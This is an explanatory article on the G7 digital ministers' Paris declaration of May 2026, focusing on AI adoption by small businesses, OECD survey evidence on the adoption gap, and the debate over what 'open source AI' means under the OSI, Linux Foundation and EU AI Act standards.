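# AI adoption, small businesses and open source in the G7's Paris digital declaration of May 2026

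## What the ministers adopted on 29 May 2026

On 29 May 2026 the digital and technology ministers of the Group of Seven (G7), an informal partnership of large advanced economies, met in Paris and adopted the four-page *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026). One of its four parts concerns the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) through the economy, above all to small firms. Two products belong to that part: a shared vocabulary for how "open" an AI model is, and an online questionnaire that small-business owners can use to judge how ready their business is for AI.

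### The G7 and the force of its texts

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Six of the countries first met in 1975 at Rambouillet, near Paris, after the first oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. The group works by consensus, without a treaty or a permanent secretariat, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G7*. The French Foreign Ministry writes in *France's action in the G7* (2025) that the G7 has "no legal existence".

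The G7 has no staff of its own, so it depends on the country that holds its one-year presidency. Italy held the presidency in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027. The presidency sets the year's priorities, hosts the leaders' summit and provides the resources for the work between summits. It also decides which ministers meet, so a subject that matters to one presidency can be dropped by the next. Digital ministers have met as a G7 group since 2016, when they gathered in Takamatsu, Japan, and France made digital policy one of its seven ministerial tracks for 2026.

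A ministerial declaration is not legally binding. The German Federal Ministry of Health explains in *The Group of Seven* that G7 decisions still carry political weight because of the members' combined economic size, and that other countries and international organisations look to them. Carrying out the decisions is mainly a national matter, as the Internationales Büro, a German office for international research cooperation, notes about the leaders' declarations. In practice, civil servants can cite a declaration's agreed wording at home, and international organisations can use it to justify their work.

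Consensus also lets one reluctant government weaken a sentence for all the others. Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* attributes the Paris text's lower ambition on data centres to American reservations. The energy part of the G7's official PDF still contains two unmatched square brackets, probably left over from a draft in which negotiators had bracketed words they had not yet agreed.

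The declaration's four priorities are secure AI, AI adoption for economic growth, the resilience and resource efficiency of the digital sector, and a safer online space for minors.

### The diagnosis

The second part, "Boosting AI Adoption for Economic Growth", is three paragraphs long. The ministers first claim that AI raises productivity and competitiveness and that support for adoption leads to growth. They add that adoption helps to ensure a market for the companies that sell AI, a reason that has more to do with suppliers than with small firms.

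The ministers then turn to problems, writing that adoption and access are "highly uneven across and within our economies". They give no figure for the gap. *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), the French G7 Presidency's press kit for the meeting, cites unnamed experiments in which AI raised productivity by about 25 to 40% on cognitive tasks and by about 15% across a business unit. It says small firms miss out on such gains largely because they lack information, as owners cannot easily tell which use of AI would suit their business.

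The needs of these firms also differ by region, sector, size and digital maturity. (G7 texts call them SMEs, small and medium-sized enterprises, or MSMEs when micro firms are included; the size thresholds vary by country.) The G7 ministers had listed almost the same differences in a statement of December 2025, along with "growth aspirations". In Paris they concluded that policy should be "targeted and proportionate", and that small firms need a simple, comparable way to assess where they stand, which is the argument for a questionnaire.

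The ministers credit openness with spreading AI and helping research, but the remaining problem is ambiguity about what "open" means, which they warn "can undermine trust and weaken AI adoption". They cite no firm, survey or study to show that it has. They seem to have in mind "open washing", described in the French press kit, in which a developer calls a model open to make it attractive without releasing enough to justify the word, and a buyer chooses the model believing it is more open than it is.

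### What there is to open

An AI model is the component of an AI system that turns an input into an output, for instance a scanned invoice into an entry in the accounts. The log-in page, the chat window and the filters around the model are other parts of the system.

Developers build a model by running a program, the **training code**, on **training data** such as text, images or records. The program computes a guess, measures how far it is from the data, and slightly adjusts a very large set of numbers to bring the next guess closer. After enough rounds, the developers freeze these numbers, called the **weights**, which determine what the model produces. Using the model requires the weights and the **deployment code**, which loads them and passes an input through them.

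The glossary of the G7's *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* (2026), the vocabulary document adopted with the declaration, follows the same division. It defines training code broadly, to include the code that cleans and filters the data, every setting used in training, the tests, and the specification of the model's architecture. This breadth matters because someone who has only the weights can run a model and, with some skill, adapt it, but cannot tell what went into it or rebuild it from scratch.

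People who have the files may use them only as the licence allows. An **open source licence** lets anyone use, inspect, modify and pass on the material without restrictions. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of the term for software, keeps a list of licences that qualify. Other licences allow a free download but restrict how people use the files, for example by ruling out commercial use, use in certain countries or use for certain purposes.

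A bookkeeping firm with twelve employees might want AI to sort its clients' invoices. If the developer keeps the model's weights private, the firm can only rent the model over the internet. The invoices go to someone else's servers, and the developer can raise the price or withdraw the model. If the weights are public, the firm can keep client data in the office by running the model on its own machine, even a laptop if it is powerful enough, as MIT Sloan points out. It can also pay any hosting company to run the model.

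Small firms may still do better to rent a closed model than to run an open one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which does research for the G7 on this subject, compared the costs. UkrINTEI's *ОЕСР*, a Ukrainian summary of the OECD's paper, reports that closed models in the cloud remain cheaper for small workloads, while open ones save money at high volume for organisations with the skills and equipment to run them. A twelve-person firm is unlikely to be one of those. Entnerd's *OECD Study*, a report on the OECD's 2026 survey of small firms, gives 61% as the share using at least one application with AI in it, and links this figure to the spread of off-the-shelf tools. The companies that build those tools work with model weights more often than the small firms that use them. Most small firms therefore benefit from open models indirectly, through a software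 supplier who can choose among models, adapt one to bookkeeping and change hosts when the price goes up.

Training code and data matter even less to the firm's daily business, since it will never retrain a large model, but they matter to whoever checks on its behalf what the model learned from. The licence is a more immediate concern. If it bans commercial use, a business cannot use the model commercially, however many files come with it, and a model described as "open" on a website may still have such a ban. The OECD counted 453 active text models in April 2026, up from 22 in January 2024, which is too many for a small firm to read every licence.

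Openness also carries risks, because a developer cannot recall a model's weights once others have downloaded them. In the Vision, the ministers acknowledge the risk of misuse, along with security vulnerabilities and supply-chain risks, but leave studying them to future work.

### Two deliverables and five verbs

The ministers responded to the ambiguity with the Vision, which sets out a graded series of labels, from models whose every component is free to use down to models whose weights come with restrictions. It describes itself as a "non-binding reference". The Open Source Initiative (2026) says its staff spent three months helping to draft the Vision.

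For the economic case, the ministers point to the OECD's *Benefits of AI openness*. France requested the paper, which excludes risks and downsides from its scope, as Digital Watch notes in *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. *Benefits of AI openness* reports that open models reach about 90% of the performance of closed ones at launch, often at a much lower price, which bears directly on adoption. It also finds a correlation across 33 countries between economic growth and open source AI activity, measured by contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub. This may be because countries with thriving economies have more programmers with time to contribute.

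The other deliverable is the G7 SME AI Readiness Tool, which the OECD based on an SME adoption blueprint from Canada's presidency. It is a free questionnaire that takes about five minutes, and the OECD put it online as a pilot titled *Is your business AI-ready?* (2026).

The ministers' verbs show how firmly they support these points. The table ranks the main verbs in the adoption passage from weakest to strongest.

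| Wording | What it refers to | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| "recognize", "underline" | AI's potential for small firms; the need for national support and for skills | A shared opinion |
| "welcome" | The OSI's help with the Vision | Thanks |
| "expect" | That the Vision will help to extend the benefits of openness | A forecast nobody has to answer for |
| "intend" | To help small firms and their workers "take the leap into AI" | A purpose, with no means attached |
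| "will be made available" | The Readiness Tool, for all companies, on the G7 AI Training Hub | A promise that an outsider can check |

The ministers promise a specific thing to a specific group only in the last line. Even there, they do not say who will do it or by when, and the declaration credits the Training Hub to a separate G7 working group on social and employment matters. The ministers do not use the word "commit" in this passage, but in the energy part they are "committed to powering AI now and in the future".

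The passage commits no money, though G7 texts sometimes do. Global Affairs Canada cites US$7.3 billion for maternal and child health at the Muskoka summit in 2010 and CAN$4.4 billion for the education of women and girls at Charlevoix in 2018. Those were summits of leaders, who can pledge such sums more easily than digital ministers can. The passage also sets no target for the share of small firms that should be using AI by a given year, although doing so would have cost nothing. The ministers give no starting figure for the unevenness they describe, so nobody could use the declaration to tell whether it has narrowed. They set no deadline, ask no government to report back, and give no one the job of checking whether companies use the Vision's labels. In the Vision, G7 members are only "encouraged" to adopt the labels.

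The British and French governments described the outcome in stronger terms than the declaration they had signed. The UK government's publication page for the *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) lists AI adoption among the G7's "commitments". In its press release *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that small firms "will be supported" through the tool to adopt AI. The French G7 Presidency promised that G7 countries would distribute the tool widely through their own adoption policies, and suggested that the Vision, if it succeeded, would be the first internationally recognised definition of an open source AI model. None of this is in the declaration, which is the text all seven governments agreed.

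### Procurement, competition and the Meta-detector

In the part on secure AI, outside the adoption passage, the ministers also recognise that governments can speed up adoption in their own agencies through guidelines for buying AI, and that private firms could refer to these guidelines too. A small company without a purchasing department could in principle ask its suppliers the same questions a ministry asks. According to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting* (Japan's Digital Agency, 2026), Vice-Minister Tomiyasu presented Japan's May 2025 guideline on procuring and using generative AI, and hoped it would serve as a model for the rest of the G7. The ministers do not connect procurement with the Vision, though asking public buyers to use its labels would have given suppliers a commercial reason to adopt them.

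In the preamble, the ministers welcome a G7 summit on competition in the inputs to AI, such as computing power, data, energy and talent. These inputs all affect what a small firm eventually pays for AI. France had hosted the summit by 4 December 2026, the date of the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

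The declaration also names one piece of open source software, the French presidency's Meta-detector. It combines several programs for spotting AI-generated content so that a user can compare their results. PEReN, a French state centre of expertise on digital regulation, built it with Viginum, a state body that tracks foreign interference online. The ministers plan further talks on detection among national experts, and say these "may also contribute" to improving the tool. France invited the other members to contribute to the tool, which an open source licence already permits.

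## 2024 and 2025: how small firms' use of AI became a G7 subject

Much of what the ministers wrote in Paris about small firms goes back to Italy's G7 presidency in 2024 and Canada's in 2025. Italy contributed an October 2024 report on manufacturing, *G7 Report on Driving Factors and Challenges of AI Adoption and Development*, in which Spallone and Bandiera (2024) argued that small manufacturers took up AI more slowly than large ones mainly because of cost. A large company can spread the fixed cost of an AI system over more sales and pay the salaries that attract specialists. Employers in the OECD surveys cited in the report named cost most often as an obstacle, followed by a lack of skills and scepticism about the technology, and named regulation least often.

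Cost does not fully explain why few small firms use AI. In September 2024 two Italian universities and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 200 small Italian firms. Only 19% used AI or were considering it, and more than half of the rest saw no lasting use for it in their business. Spallone and Bandiera suggest that owners give such answers either because few AI products exist yet for their businesses or because they underestimate what they could already buy. An information campaign could help only the owners who have overlooked useful products.

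They advised company leaders to digitise their operating data before buying AI, start where they expected the highest return, and buy rather than build if money was short. They also suggested that small firms could develop tools together, often from open source software. The French G7 Presidency later cited the Italian report's case for shared infrastructure in support of its work on open source AI. The report is weak support for that work, since the shared infrastructure Spallone and Bandiera describe consists mainly of computing centres and innovation hubs in Canada and Germany.

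### The gap between small and large firms

Canada widened the subject from manufacturing to all sectors. In June 2025 the G7 leaders, meeting at Kananaskis, Alberta, committed to helping small firms adopt AI. The Canadian government asked the OECD for a study and helped pay for it. According to the OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises* (2025), 11.9% of firms with 10 to 49 employees used AI, compared with 20.4% of firms with 50 to 249 employees and 40% of firms with 250 or more.

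These figures cover the OECD's member countries in 2024 or the latest year available. That was 2020 for the United Kingdom and 2021 for Japan and the United States, before ChatGPT came out. The figures leave out businesses with fewer than ten employees, which are most businesses. The gap is still probably real, because OECD researchers found it even when they compared firms in the same sector and allowed for differences such as age. It is also wider for AI than for older technologies. Small firms were about half as likely as large ones to buy cloud computing, but less than a third as likely to use AI.

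The OECD also collected newer figures for the G7 countries from national sources. They appear in *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, the G7 policy document that Canada's presidency drew up using the study. In the table, a ratio of 2 means that large firms were twice as likely as small ones to use AI.

| Country and year | Firms using AI | Ratio of large to small firms | "Small" (employees) | "Large" (employees) |
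|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2025 | 12.2% | 1.90 | 5–19 | 100+ |
| France, 2024 | 9.91% | 3.85 | 10–49 | 250+ |
| Germany, 2024 | 19.75% | 2.85 | 10–49 | 250+ |
| Italy, 2024 | 8.2% | 4.72 | 10–49 | 250+ |
| Japan, 2024 | 18.4% | 2.01 | 100–199 | 300+ |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | 20.5% | 1.89 | 10–49 | 250+ |
| United States, 2025 | 9.25% | 1.67 | 20–49 | 250+ |

The last two columns show why this ratio is a poor basis for ranking the seven countries. Japan's "small" firms would count as medium-sized in Europe, and the Japanese survey covers connected devices as well as AI. France, Germany and Italy can be compared because they use the same European survey. In Germany, 16.9% of small firms and 48.2% of large ones used AI. The large-firm rates were 32.7% in France and 32.5% in Italy, and dividing them by the ratios in the table gives about 8.5% for small French firms and 6.9% for small Italian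 ones. Small German firms were therefore about twice as likely to use AI as small French ones.

The G7 Blueprint also includes a second set of rates by firm size, from a report by Mila (2025), an AI institute in Montreal, and Canada's two other national AI institutes. The two sets are not very consistent. In the second set, the US rate is 3.4% for firms with 10 to 19 employees and 7.2% for those with 250 or more, but the overall US rate in the table is 9.25%. The second set's rate for small and medium-sized British firms ranges from about 8% to 26%, depending on the survey.

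Official figures for 2025 are higher everywhere. *SME AI adoption gap widens* (2026), from the International Council for Small Business, a research association, compares them with those for 2023. Across OECD countries, the share of firms using AI rose from 7% to 17.5% among small firms, from 13.6% to 29.5% among medium-sized firms, and from 30.4% to 52.1% among large firms. The gap between small and large firms grew from about 23 to 35 percentage points, but the ratio of the large-firm rate to the small-firm rate fell from more than four to about three because small firms started so low. Ministers can therefore cite the percentage-point gap to call adoption "highly uneven" or the ratio to show progress.

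### Four types of adopter

Because averages don't help governments much in deciding what to offer a particular firm, the OECD proposed a taxonomy that sorts small firms by three dimensions. One is digital maturity, which is how fully a firm has built digital technology into its operations, strategy and culture. It includes the staff's skills and the managers' openness to new methods.

Complexity of AI use is the technical depth of the tools. The scale starts at no AI use, then moves up to embedded AI, such as the spam filter in an email program, and off-the-shelf tools, such as a public chatbot. The higher levels are customised tools, which a firm adapts to its own data or sector, and frontier systems, including agents that carry out a series of steps on their own.

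The scope of AI application is how much of the firm uses AI. At the lowest level, one person or team tries it for a single purpose. With functional use, a few departments use AI without coordinating, while with cross-functional use, most departments use it and share some data and rules. At the highest level, the whole firm uses AI, and it informs strategic decisions.

Plotting complexity against scope gives four types. The examples below are real firms that the OECD interviewed or surveyed.

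| Type | Use of AI | Example | Policy that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Novice | Simple tools, few uses | A San Francisco coffee roaster that writes product descriptions and marketing emails with ChatGPT | Awareness campaigns, basic training, advice, grants for first trials |
| AI Optimiser | Simple tools in many departments | A bakery in Sèvres, near Paris, that uses AI for customer service, recipes and product design | Part-funded staff training, subsidies for pre-approved tools, go-betweens who connect firms with suppliers |
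| AI Explorer | Custom tools, narrow use | A tiny Tokyo wholesaler whose AI agents answer foreign buyers and help with negotiations | Computing power, good data, long-term research funding |
| AI Champion | Advanced tools throughout the firm | A Cambridge biotech company that trains its own models to find treatments for rare diseases | Large computing facilities, skilled staff, links with universities; less direct subsidy |

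A Novice can advance in two ways. The coffee roaster could use the same chatbot for its accounts, purchasing and staff rota, which would make it an Optimiser, or it could have someone build a model that predicts demand for each blend, which would make it an Explorer. The first requires training and coordination and the second requires data and specialists, so a government that offers every firm the same subsidy will waste some of it. The G7 Blueprint, which renames the Champions "AI Transformers", adds that complex incentives are unlikely to help Novices who lack basic digital foundations.

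The taxonomy has weaknesses as a guide to policy. Digital maturity has no axis of its own and is shown only by darker shading towards the Champions' corner, although a firm can be very digital and use hardly any AI. The line between "a few" and "most" departments also means little in a business of five people. The largest omission is firms that do not use AI, which made up 88% of small firms on the OECD's own figures. The OECD left them out because their needs differ from those of adopters, and it recommends little for them beyond clear information about AI's benefits and limits. The questionnaire that the OECD built for France in 2026 applies this taxonomy to individual firms.

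### The Blueprint

On 9 December 2025 the G7's industry and digital ministers met in Montreal and "welcomed" the Blueprint, which Canada's presidency had written with input from the other members. Many sentences in the Blueprint begin "G7 countries should". The ministers were more guarded in their own statement, writing that they "see value in" several of the same measures.

The first two of the G7 Blueprint's six groups of recommendations concern infrastructure. The Blueprint recommends that governments keep investing in broadband, especially in rural areas, with clear targets for speed and price. It also recommends that they give small firms affordable access to shared computing centres, encourage voluntary data sharing, and support a marketplace of certified AI tools. Governments could also offer credits towards the cost of cloud services.

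Two more groups deal with people. Canada wanted owners and managers to learn enough about AI to draw up a plan for using it, with a business goal, a budget and a small pilot before any large purchase. It recommended joint training programmes, so that a firm of ten people does not have to pay for a course alone, and temporary placements of AI specialists in small firms.

The finance proposals include public guarantees for lenders, joint purchases of AI licences, and advice bundled with loans. Local banks could assess a customer's readiness for AI as part of lending, an early form of the self-assessment idea that France took up. Under the last group of proposals, regulators would provide simple compliance checklists and make rules more compatible across borders.

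This is a sensible list, but it has no order of priority, no costs, no dates, and no evidence on which measures had raised adoption where governments had tried them. The money was in national programmes, which the G7 (2025) listed in a companion document on the same day. The British government, for example, had committed £2 billion to its AI Opportunities Action Plan and was working with 11 large companies to train 7.5 million workers by 2030. The OECD reports that France had launched Osez l'IA ("Dare to use AI") in July 2025 with €200 million, which pays for subsidised assessments of firms and 300 "AI ambassadors". Both plans are older than the Blueprint, so neither resulted from it.

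The Paris work on openness also began in Canada's documents. The G7 Blueprint recommends exploring how open source AI could make adoption cheaper for small firms, provided that it respects intellectual property and that someone maintains it. In their statement, the G7 ministers wrote that "open-source and open-weight" models could draw on more developers and be easier to adapt, but they did not define either term.

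### The 2026 survey and its 61%

The OECD's annual survey of small firms (D4SME, or Digital for SMEs) was the first large test of the taxonomy. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports answers from 2,018 firms in 12 countries, collected in late 2025 and early 2026. Companies such as Amazon, Rakuten and Wolt passed the questionnaire to the businesses on their platforms. Nearly three quarters of the respondents were self-employed or had fewer than ten employees, and 42% were retailers.

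The national samples vary widely in size. Japan supplied 1,376 answers, France 56, Italy 37 and the United States 23. For most results, Bianchini and colleagues weighted each country equally, so one American answer counts for about as much as 60 Japanese ones. They state that the sample is not representative.

Of the 61% of firms that used AI, 76% were Novices, 15.3% Optimisers, 5% Explorers and 3.6% Champions. About three quarters of the answers behind this breakdown came from Japan, and Bianchini and colleagues pooled them here without weighting, so the 76% is closer to a Japanese figure than an international one. The most common use of off-the-shelf tools was writing marketing content (70%), followed by drafting documents (56%), as one would expect from a sample with many online shops.

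The 61% is more than three times the official rate for small firms in 2025 and about twice the rate for medium-sized ones. Bianchini and colleagues attribute most of the difference to recruitment, since businesses that sell through online platforms already use digital tools. Spallone and Bandiera had pointed out in 2024 that voluntary surveys also tend to attract firms interested in technology, whereas national business surveys are usually compulsory. Firm size, however, should have lowered the D4SME result, because very small firms generally use AI less than larger ones and the sample included many with fewer than ten employees, which official figures exclude.

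Recruitment is probably only part of the explanation. The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* found that 31% of small and medium-sized firms used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The OECD describes the survey, carried out in seven countries in 2024, as representative. Official statistics for about the same time showed only 11.9% of small firms and 20.4% of medium-sized firms using AI of any kind. The two sets of figures cover different countries and are based on different questions. A manager who fills in a government form about "AI technologies" may not think of a colleague who drafts letters with a chatbot. The official statistics are still the better guide to the gap between small and large firms, because firms of all sizes answer the same questions.

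The survey's respondents most often named maintenance costs (39%), lack of time for training (38%) and hardware costs (37%) as obstacles to using digital tools in general. In the OECD's survey on generative AI, non-users in four G7 countries gave their reasons for not using it. In Canada and the United Kingdom the most common reason was that the technology did not suit the company's work. German firms thought their clients would disapprove, and Japanese firms said their employees lacked the skills. As with the Italian poll of 2024, it is unclear whether the Canadian and British owners are right about their own business. A five-minute questionnaire might change the minds of those who are wrong, but low adoption is not a failure in trades where AI does not suit the work.

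The evidence is better that firms lack information about public support. According to Bianchini and colleagues, only about 16% of respondents had received government help with digitalisation, and 65% of the others did not know that any existed, although all 12 countries had such programmes. Many small firms would therefore benefit more from hearing about existing programmes than from a new one. Still, respondents most often asked for direct financial aid (64%), while 24% asked for cheaper and more flexible training.

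### The evidence on productivity

The case for this effort rests on the belief that AI makes small firms more productive. The French G7 Presidency cited gains of 25 to 40% on cognitive tasks and 15% across a business unit, but did not name the experiments behind these figures. Readers therefore cannot check who took part, what they did, how researchers measured the gains or how large the employers were. A business unit is normally part of a larger company, so the 15% figure is a doubtful guide to what a firm of twelve people would gain.

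A gain on one task is also much smaller for the firm as a whole. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's staff spend a fifth of their hours on letters and reports, and AI makes them 25% more productive at it. The writing then takes 80% as long, which saves 4% of the firm's hours. With a 40% gain, the saving is just under 6%. Learning the tool and checking its output take up some of the saved time, and the firm also has to pay for the subscription. It earns more only if it fills the remaining free hours with work that clients pay for.

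The OECD reviews many studies of whole firms, which are more relevant. Firms that use AI usually have labour productivity at least 4% higher than firms of similar size in the same sector, and in some estimates the difference exceeds 15%. Much of this difference exists because firms that are already productive are more likely to adopt AI. In Italy in 2020, the share of AI users was 240% higher among the most productive tenth of firms than among the least productive tenth. When researchers account for factors such as fast internet, cloud services and staff with computing skills, AI users' productivity advantage shrinks considerably.

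Two further findings in the OECD paper are discouraging for small firms. French companies that developed AI themselves gained more than those that bought it, and small firms mostly buy it. Among American manufacturers, productivity fell after adoption before it rose, because the firms had to reorganise their work first. Large companies can survive such a drop more easily than small ones. However, several of these studies use data from before the current generative tools, which are cheaper and need far less preparation, so small firms may be able to gain more today than the studies suggest.

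Small firms' own reports are mildly positive. In the D4SME survey, 54% of AI users saw at least a moderate benefit, including 21% who saw a significant or transformational one, while 44% saw little or none. Among Japanese respondents, the smallest businesses were the most enthusiastic, with 33% of the self-employed reporting a significant or transformational effect, compared with 22% of medium-sized firms. Bianchini and colleagues also found that only 2% of Japanese firms with isolated uses called the effect transformational, compared with 23% of those using AI throughout the business. All these figures reflect respondents' opinions rather than measured output. Satisfaction could also lead to wider use, rather than the reverse, since owners who are pleased with a first trial will naturally extend it.

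The OECD cites estimates that AI could add between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the G7 over ten years. The upper end is close to what computers and the internet added in the United States in the mid-1990s. For Italy and Japan, the upper estimate is about 0.8 points, partly because of slower adoption and a different mix of industries. Small firms matter to such estimates because so many of them have yet to adopt AI. But a firm that uses a chatbot subscription twice a month counts as an adopter even if its output doesn't change. The G7 ministers had recognised this in Montreal, where they wrote that productivity gains at company level were necessary in addition to widespread use. Their claim in Paris that support for adoption leads to growth holds only if firms become more productive by using AI.

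## 2024 to early 2026: the dispute over what open source AI means

Developers and officials had argued about the meaning of open source AI for more than two years before the G7 ministers described it as contested. The term "open source" dates from 1998. Its backers wanted to replace "free software", which newcomers took to mean software that cost nothing, according to *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, a commentary by the software analyst firm RedMonk. For ordinary software, the Open Source Definition provides a yes-or-no test. The developer must use an open source licence and supply the source code, the text that programmers write, in the form a programmer would prefer to work on.

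### Why the software test does not settle the matter

Source code is enough for software because anyone who has it can find a fault, correct it and rebuild the program with a standard tool, the compiler. An AI model has no equivalent text, since nobody can read its weights as instructions. A company can release the weights under a genuine open source licence and still withhold the training code and data that produced them.

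Such a release resembles a program shipped without its source code, except that weights are easier to modify. Whether weights alone are enough depends on what someone wants to change. The bookkeeping firm's software supplier could continue training a model on a few thousand of its own invoices, which is called fine-tuning, and get a better invoice sorter without the original data. But it could not find out whether that data included confidential documents, or remove them and retrain the model.

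There is also a legal problem. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) points out that open source licences suit code, whereas weights are data, which most of these licences do not mention. The paper calls this an untested grey area and warns that a developer might demand royalties once a model has become popular. *AI openness*, an OECD primer for policymakers from August 2025, says that the term "open source", which comes from software, does not fully fit AI.

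### The OSI's definition and its rule on training data

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. An AI system qualifies if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "Data Information". The same requirements apply to a complete system, a model or a set of weights, so a developer who publishes only weights cannot call them "open source weights".

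Data Information is a description of the training data that would let a skilled person build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer must explain where all the data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them, including any data it cannot share. It must also list the data that others can get, free or for a fee, and say where to get them. A model trained on patient records could qualify without releasing the records. Another hospital could follow the description to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

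The data rule was the most "hotly debated" part of the draft, according to Tech Brew's *A new definition of open source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024). The final definition asks for descriptions and lists, but the Open Source Initiative's staff write in *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that data which anyone may legally copy and reshare "must be shared". A developer who read only the definition could reasonably think a list of links was enough. The G7's Vision later allowed fewer exceptions, as the Open Source Initiative acknowledged.

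Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Five passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had unsuitable licences, or both. The Open Source Initiative stresses that these results are not certifications.

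### Can a model be open source without its data?

Critics object that if developers may withhold training data, they can call a model "open source" even though nobody else can reproduce it. RedMonk accepts this as a legitimate complaint. Withholding the data affects trust as well as research, because outsiders have to rely on the developer's description of it. For example, they cannot check whether the training data included the questions in a benchmark test, which would make the model's score unreliable.

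The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) reply is mainly legal. Laws that let developers train on certain data often forbid them to share it, and privacy rules protect medical records. Countries also define the public domain differently, so a developer in one country cannot guarantee that a user in another may copy the same files. RedMonk adds that some datasets are too large to share in practice. The OSI argues that requiring all the data would reduce open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. It also notes that the open source software definition never required developers to guarantee that others could rebuild a program exactly.

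This is a good argument for exempting data that the developer cannot share, but not data that it prefers to withhold.

The OSI's other, weaker argument is that training data are not the equivalent of source code, because practitioners do not necessarily use them when they modify a trained model. Volunteers who helped draft the definition had rated the code for training and data processing as more important than the data. But many practitioners need only the weights and some fine-tuning code, so by the same test the OSI's demand for the complete training code looks excessive too.

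Some in the industry wanted a less demanding definition. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, a group called the Open Weights Alliance presented an Open Weights Definition, which guarantees only the freedoms to use and to share. *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), by the British open technology non-profit OpenUK, includes that definition and reports that only 25 organisations, including Mozilla, SUSE and EleutherAI, and 170 individuals had endorsed the OSI definition. Few of these endorsers were developers, and many had helped write the OSI definition.

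### Grading models by what they include

The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open source projects, had published a different approach, the Model Openness Framework, in March 2024, before the OSI finished its definition. White and colleagues noticed that "open" could mean either that a model had an open licence or that its developer had released a lot of material. Their framework uses "openness" only for the licence and "completeness" for the amount of material. It lists 17 components and sorts models into three classes, each including everything in the class below.

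| Class | Components it adds | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card, sample outputs (optional) | Study, modify and redistribute the model, and build products on it |
| II, Open Tooling | Training code, code for running the model, evaluation code, evaluation data, supporting libraries and tools | Test the developer's claims, find and fix faults |
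| I, Open Science | Research paper, training datasets, data-processing code, weights from earlier stages of training, metadata (optional) | Inspect the whole process and try to reproduce the model |

A model card is a short document on a model's intended uses, performance and risks, and a data card summarises what is in a dataset. A model therefore needs to come with more than its weights to qualify for even the lowest class.

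To reach a class, a developer must release every required component under a suitable licence. Code needs an open source licence, while weights should preferably have an open data licence and documents a Creative Commons one. White and colleagues count GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, as open because it has the Apache 2.0 licence. They count BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, as only "source-available" because its licence restricts how people may use it. A licence therefore either qualifies or doesn't, and the classes differ only in which components they require. The exception is the training datasets, which Class I requires but accepts under any licence or none, probably for the same legal reasons that troubled the OSI.

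According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, the OSI built on this work by attaching licensing requirements to 11 of the framework's components. The two standards still differ. The framework requires data-processing code and datasets only for Class I, while the OSI always requires the code but not all the datasets. A Class III model can fail the OSI's test because its developer has not released the training code.

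Other groups scored models for openness instead of sorting them into classes. According to *How Open Are Open Models*, researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands assessed 40 language models and six image generators on 14 characteristics, giving one point for open, half a point for partially open and none for closed. Most of the models that developers described as open offered open weights at best, OpenUK reports. When Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent tester of AI models, launched its own openness index in December 2025, no model got full marks.

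Stanford University's transparency index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including how they made them. According to OpenUK, IBM scored 95 in December 2025, while DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both had published the weights of popular models for anyone to download.

Scores are convenient for ranking models but can mislead a business buyer. A model could score highly because of its documentation and still have a licence that bans commercial use. The Linux Foundation's classes avoid this because a restrictive licence disqualifies a model however good its documentation is. But checking 17 components is a lot of work for the owner of a small firm.

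### What the label is worth under EU law

The term "free and open-source" also has legal consequences in the European Union. Since 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, but it exempts providers of free and open-source models from some of these duties. To qualify, providers must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They do not have to publish the training code or data, so a model can be "free and open-source" under EU law but fail to meet the OSI's definition.

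The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties that fall away. The provider no longer has to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- supply documentation to companies that build the model into their own products
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere

The developer of an openly licensed model must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

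The guidelines also rule out several common licence terms. A provider loses the exemption if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires an extra licence once a product passes a certain number of users. It may still forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the ban is proportionate. The OSI does not accept even these bans, because it insists on use "for any purpose". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

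These exemptions give developers a limited reason to claim the label. They do not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The companies with the largest models therefore avoid no duties by calling them open source, and the exemptions benefit developers of smaller models, especially those outside the EU. Wrongly claiming the label has also become riskier since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties with fines.

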